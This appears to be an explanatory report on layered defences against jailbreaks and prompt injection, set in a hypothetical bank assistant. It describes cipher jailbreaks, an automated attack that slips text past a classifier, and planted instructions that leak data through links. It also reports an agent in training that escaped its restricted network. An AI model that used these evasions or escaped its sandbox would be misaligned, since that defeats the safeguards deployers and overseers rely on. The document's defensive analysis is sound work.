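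Much of the improvement comes from the stronger models' ability to read disguised text. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, and the stronger models could decode some that Haiku 4.5 could not. Losses were still larger on questions that needed more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the set that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the set that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a longer, multi-step task, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost 40%. Such losses may therefore still slow down an attacker who wants the model to carry out a whole project.

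Classifiers can also push attackers towards disguises that do more damage to the model's ability. Anthropic's biology classifier stopped most of the 28 jailbreaks. Some complex ciphers got past it in 52–92% of attempts, but they reduced the model's ability by about a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack described earlier, was the exception, evading the classifier with very little loss of ability. It adds text that misleads the classifier and that the model can ignore. Improving this text to fool the classifier more thoroughly did not make the model's answers worse.

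The experiments used only Claude models and harmless questions, so the losses might differ for other models or for harmful requests. Even so, the paper advises developers not to rely on weaker answers when arguing that a model is safe to release.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would hold back new frontier models from general release until its protection against misuse improved. Four months earlier, FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, so Anthropic apparently wants its filters to do more than resist common attacks.

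## What each further layer adds

A second filter helps only with the attacks that the first one misses. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their mistakes were unrelated, but 10% if both missed the same attacks.

### The arithmetic of two filters

Suppose each filter misses a share *m* of attacks, and the bank blocks a message if either filter flags it. An attack then gets through only if both filters miss it, which happens with probability

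*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between the two filters' misses. A correlation of 0 means that the misses are unrelated, and 1 means that both filters miss exactly the same attacks. With *m* at 10% and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%.

The second filter also adds false alarms. If each filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and those errors are unrelated, the pair blocks 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, of them. At that rate, 10,000 harmless messages a day would produce 199 false alarms instead of 100. The bank could instead block a message only when both filters flag it. This almost eliminates false alarms, but any attack that fools either filter gets through.

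| Correlation of errors | Either may block: attacks missed | Either may block: harmless messages blocked | Both must agree: attacks missed | Both must agree: harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.99% | 19% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.5% | 14.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 10% | 1% |

The table assumes the same correlation for misses and false alarms, but this may not hold for real filters. The worst pair would miss the same attacks but raise false alarms on different messages. With that pair, the bank would stop no more attackers than with one filter, and would wrongly flag nearly twice as many customers.

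A bank can estimate the overlap by giving both filters the same attacks and counting how many of the first filter's misses the second also misses. If the misses are unrelated, the second filter should miss about 10% of those attacks. At a correlation of 0.5, it would miss 55%. In the bank's invented trial, the jailbreak filter missed only 6 of 60 attacks, too few to tell these cases apart with much confidence, so the bank would need several hundred test attacks. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers test safeguards separately to find the weak component and together to find problems that appear only in combination.

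Two layers are most worth combining when they read different text or use different signals. Two prompt filters from different vendors still read the same words, so a role-play scene may fool both. An input filter and an output check read different text, while Anthropic's probe and text classifier use different signals. Even if two layers' failures have a low correlation on a fixed set of attacks, the correlation may be higher against someone who searches for prompts that fool both. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker who learns which layer refused a request can work on each layer separately, so customers should see the same refusal whichever layer produced it.

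The layers that add the most are often those that don't depend on judging a single prompt. OpenAI describes its own combination of layers in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026), and a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists four: training the model to behave as intended, restricting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. For publicly released models, OpenAI relies mainly on training, classifiers and after-the-fact investigations.

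### Checks on the reply

An output check can block answers to disguised requests that got past the input filter. It delays every reply, and the bank still pays to generate the answers it blocks.

Some output checks don't need to judge the text. An instruction planted in a document can make the model write a link or an image address that sends the customer's data to an outside server. After a security researcher reported a leak of this kind through images, Microsoft blocked that route and then took similar steps against certain untrusted links. If a bank's assistant only needs to link to the bank's own website, the bank can remove every other address, which works however the attacker worded the instruction. This occasionally removes a link that a customer would have found useful.

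### Monitoring accounts over time

Alerts let a security team respond to the person behind a blocked prompt. Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace assistant, blocks attacks one interaction at a time. *How Microsoft Defender helps security teams detect prompt injection attacks* (Nakibly, 2025) describes alerts that Microsoft added because a determined attacker will keep adjusting the prompt. The alerts report attempts from a user, internet address or session that Microsoft's security software already considers risky, and the security team can respond by disabling the user. If the attack came from a shared file, the record identifies the file, so the team can investigate its source instead of blaming the employee who opened it.

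Microsoft offers similar alerts to companies that build their own applications. *The Microsoft Defender for AI Alerts* (Hadidi, 2025) distinguishes a jailbreak attempt that the filter blocked from one that it detected but let through because of the deployer's settings or because its confidence was low. Microsoft gives both alerts medium severity. A bank should probably look at the second kind first, since the model received those messages.

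Other alerts use evidence that a prompt filter doesn't have, such as a connection through the anonymity network Tor or a change in how an application uses its tools. Microsoft rates unusual tool use as low severity, even though it can mean an attack has already passed the filters. A bank whose assistant can move money might reasonably rank it higher.

Monitoring also covers attacks split into harmless-looking pieces, which no check on a single message can recognise. After releasing a model, OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for users involved in hacking, biological weapons or copying the model's abilities. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI sees gathering evidence across several accounts as an advantage of this approach.

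The main weakness is that an investigation usually starts after the model has answered. The response can also be slow, as in an incident in OpenAI's research that involved a model in training and not a user. On September 20, 2026, an agent found a way out of its restricted network and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI's system now pauses such work automatically. A bank would need a similar automatic hold on payments, because a transfer could clear before anyone read the alert.

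Keeping these records reduces privacy more than filtering does, because a filter can discard each message after scoring it. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that Anthropic's system for letting companies keep these records in their own cloud storage entered public beta in November 2026. A bank could also keep less, storing only the time, category and score of each flag, and the full text of flagged messages for a few weeks. Staff would then see that an account had raised forty flags, but they couldn't look back for a pattern in messages that raised none.

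### Rate limits and suspensions

A rate limit caps how many messages an account can send in a given time. Filters are weak against repeated attempts, and a rate limit slows these down without having to recognise an attack. At 30 messages an hour, 1,000 attempts from one account would take more than 33 hours, giving staff time to notice. Few customers type that fast, so the limit would rarely affect them. The only extra customer data it requires is a message count.

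Rate limits also protect the bank's budget. Hadidi describes "wallet attacks", in which somebody floods an application with requests in order to run up its bill. Every request could be a harmless question about opening hours, so a content filter wouldn't block them. Hadidi recommends spending caps as well as limits on the number of requests.

Suspension goes further by stopping all attempts from the account. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Suspending the account after five blocked attempts would cut that to about 5%. The attacker would then need about 20 accounts to make 100 attempts. Opening that many is easy on a service that asks only for an email address and much harder at a bank that checks identity documents.

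Innocent customers can also collect flags, though random false alarms would rarely get one suspended. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages at random, a customer who sends 20 messages a month would have roughly a one in 730,000 chance of five false alarms in a month, and among 100,000 such customers the bank would wrongly suspend about one every seven months. In practice, false alarms depend on what a customer writes about. The customer whose ex is making threats may quote them in every message and reach five flags in an afternoon. The bank should therefore count attempts to override the assistant separately from messages about violence, and a suspension should block access only to the assistant, so that customers can still reach their money.

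Penalties can increase in steps. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) warns that people who bypass its safeguards may lose access. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) describes a warning and a 24-hour suspension for users who request sexual material about children, with permanent removal possible for repeat offenders. A bank would probably want a gentler first step for a customer who has only asked its assistant to adopt a harmless persona.

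Suspensions need staff to review them, because some will be wrong. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* that users can appeal and that it reserves in-depth investigations for a small number of cases with signs of serious real-world harm. Better classifiers reduce this work. OpenAI released a new classifier for abusive images that, in early tests with partner companies, flagged 48% fewer images while catching the same number of abusive ones. Reviewers would therefore have about half as many images to check.

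### Identity checks for sensitive uses

Verifying users, as the programmes for security workers do, lets the provider know who is asking, which a filter can't judge from the words alone. OpenAI counts two such programmes, Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences, among its protections against misuse. Users give up some privacy and have to wait, and the provider needs people to review applications.

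A bank already knows who its customers are, so it can easily add an identity check. Before the assistant discusses a change of address, for example, the bank could ask the customer to confirm the login on a registered phone. This takes a few seconds and would stop someone who had stolen only a password. It wouldn't stop a customer from attacking the assistant through their own account, but it would help establish who was responsible.

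### Permissions enforced outside the model

Microsoft divides defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. Filters and system prompts are probabilistic, while permissions can be deterministic because ordinary software enforces them regardless of what the model outputs. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where they are available. It describes reliable detection of planted instructions as an open research problem, so it designs applications on the assumption that some will get through.

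In the bank's assistant, a permission on reading transactions could work as follows:

1. The customer logs in, and the bank's software records the customer's identity outside the conversation.
2. The model asks for a list of transactions and supplies only the dates.
3. The software adds the account number from the login record.
4. The database checks that this login may read the account, then returns the transactions.

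The model never chooses the account, so even if a customer convinced it that they were the bank's chief executive, the software would return only that customer's transactions. If the model chose the account number and the database accepted it without checking, the same lie could expose another person's finances.

Hadidi recommends a similar separation for actions. The model proposes a tool call, and another layer checks it against the deployer's policy before running it. For refunds, the policy might allow up to £20 per customer per month and require the original fee to appear on the account. The software can check both conditions without interpreting the conversation.

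Permissions protect against the most serious failure of the filters, in which an attack gets past all of them and reaches a tool. They add little delay and require no extra monitoring of customers. Their main drawbacks are the programming work and the lost usefulness. An assistant that can read only one account can't help a customer who manages an elderly parent's money, unless the bank builds a way to record that authority. A permission rule also guarantees only the limit it sets. A £20 refund limit doesn't stop the assistant from giving bad advice, and if many customers found a way to trigger wrongful £20 refunds, the total could still be large.

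Restricting data from untrusted sources can close some of the remaining gaps. Microsoft's FIDES system does this through information-flow control, which labels data and restricts where it may go. A bank could similarly label an uploaded letter as untrusted and refuse any payment whose destination came from it. This would block a payment to an account named in a fraudster's hidden instruction, but it would also stop a customer from paying a genuine invoice by uploading it, unless the bank allowed an exception with the customer's approval.

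### Human approval of consequential actions

Human approval covers actions that the permissions allow but that would be wrong in a particular case. For example, Microsoft's email assistant can draft a message, but the user has to approve the text and send it. An instruction hidden in an incoming email might change the draft, but the user has a chance to notice before sending it.

People approve too readily when software asks too often. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding assistant approved roughly 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Most of the proposed actions were probably fine, so the 93% doesn't by itself prove carelessness, but a harmful request would arrive after a long run of harmless ones. A bank should therefore ask for approval only when an action is hard to reverse.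 It should also show the amount and recipient exactly as the payment system will use them, because a planted instruction could alter a summary written by the model too.

The right person to approve an action depends on who might be attacking. A customer can protect themselves against a fraudster's letter by refusing a payment they don't recognise. But a customer who has tricked the assistant into offering an undeserved refund will approve it, so a member of staff has to make that decision. If the assistant proposed 300 refunds a day and each took two minutes to check, the bank would need ten hours of staff time daily. It could reduce this work by automatically approving small refunds that meet the written policy, but it would have to accept some losses.

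### How providers learn of jailbreaks and fix them

Some jailbreaks will get past every layer that judges text, so it also matters how quickly somebody reports and fixes them. The provider may retrain a classifier, change the surrounding software or train the model further. Microsoft addresses the whole class of attack as well as the reported example, which is why the report about images also led it to block certain links. If a provider fixed only the exact prompt, an attacker could try a slightly different one. But a broad fix can block more harmless requests, as Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 did during routine coding.

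Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that outside researchers often have no good way to report the jailbreaks they find. In August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete reporting routes. For jailbreaks that could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, both companies required researchers to be accepted into a programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from any security-flaw reporting programmes they had.

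Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, had tried one of the alternatives. In October 2025, he emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Google directs users to feedback buttons in its products, which let them report a bad answer but not describe the method that produced it.

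The secrecy rules are harder to judge. Publishing a universal jailbreak before the developer has fixed it could help many attackers at once. Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge this and would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but they object to secrecy without an end date. Participants in Anthropic's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks may not disclose even resolved jailbreaks without permission, and it is unclear whether a researcher who finds one that works on several companies' models may tell the other companies. In traditional software security, researchers usually keep a flaw private for a few months and can then publish.

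Developers also grade the severity of reports about their own products, often by unpublished criteria. A low grade makes the developer look better and may reduce what it owes the researcher. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits could discourage companies from acknowledging reports, since a written record might later help a plaintiff. They offer little direct evidence that this fear explains any particular failure to acknowledge a report. Their account of the missing channels is stronger because it rests mostly on the companies' published rules. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has first-hand experience of how companies treat testers and a professional interest in it.

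Google objects that jailbreaks take long-term work across several disciplines to fix, so a system designed for ordinary software bugs doesn't suit them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Even if a full fix does take that long, a report could still help Google add a temporary filter or watch for the technique.

Anthropic already runs a more open programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers may publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic and may alert other affected companies, but they aren't paid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want similar channels for other dangers, open all year, with published grading criteria and a way to appeal.

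They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them, alert every affected developer and publish figures on how long fixes take. It would be modelled on CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process, but it still depends on developers choosing to respond. A central collection of working jailbreaks would attract thieves, so the clearinghouse would need strong security.

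The present arrangement leaves deployers poorly informed. If a confidentiality agreement covers a jailbreak, the bank may never hear that its assistant is vulnerable. It can ask its provider to promise to report serious weaknesses, and it can set up an address for reports from customers and researchers. When a report arrives, the bank can't retrain a rented model, but it can disable a tool, tighten a filter or add a topic rule while the provider works on a fix. If the bank adds the attack to its test set, it can check whether a later update has reopened the weakness.

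### What a jailbreak of the bank's assistant could still do

Suppose an attacker gets past every filter, but the assistant can read only the logged-in customer's account and has no tool that changes anything. The attacker can't use it to see another customer's balance or move money. A jailbreak could still cause other harm:

- **Embarrassing or harmful replies.** The assistant could produce insults or dangerous instructions under the bank's logo. A customer could publish a screenshot even if nobody acted on the reply.
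- **False promises.** The assistant could invent a fee waiver or recommend a share. It couldn't pay the refund, but staff would have to deal with the complaint, and the bank might face a legal dispute.
- **Exposed instructions.** A customer could obtain the system prompt, so the bank shouldn't put passwords or confidential fraud rules in it.
- **Fraud against the customer.** A planted instruction in an uploaded letter could make the assistant recommend a fraudster's phone number. If the bank hadn't restricted links, it might also send the customer's transactions to an outside server.
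- **Faster misuse of a stolen login.** A thief could ask for a summary of a year's spending, including the customer's regular payments and usual shops, and use it to make a later scam more convincing. The permission check would allow this, because the login is valid.
- **Higher bills.** Somebody could use the assistant as a free general-purpose chatbot until it reached a rate limit or spending cap.
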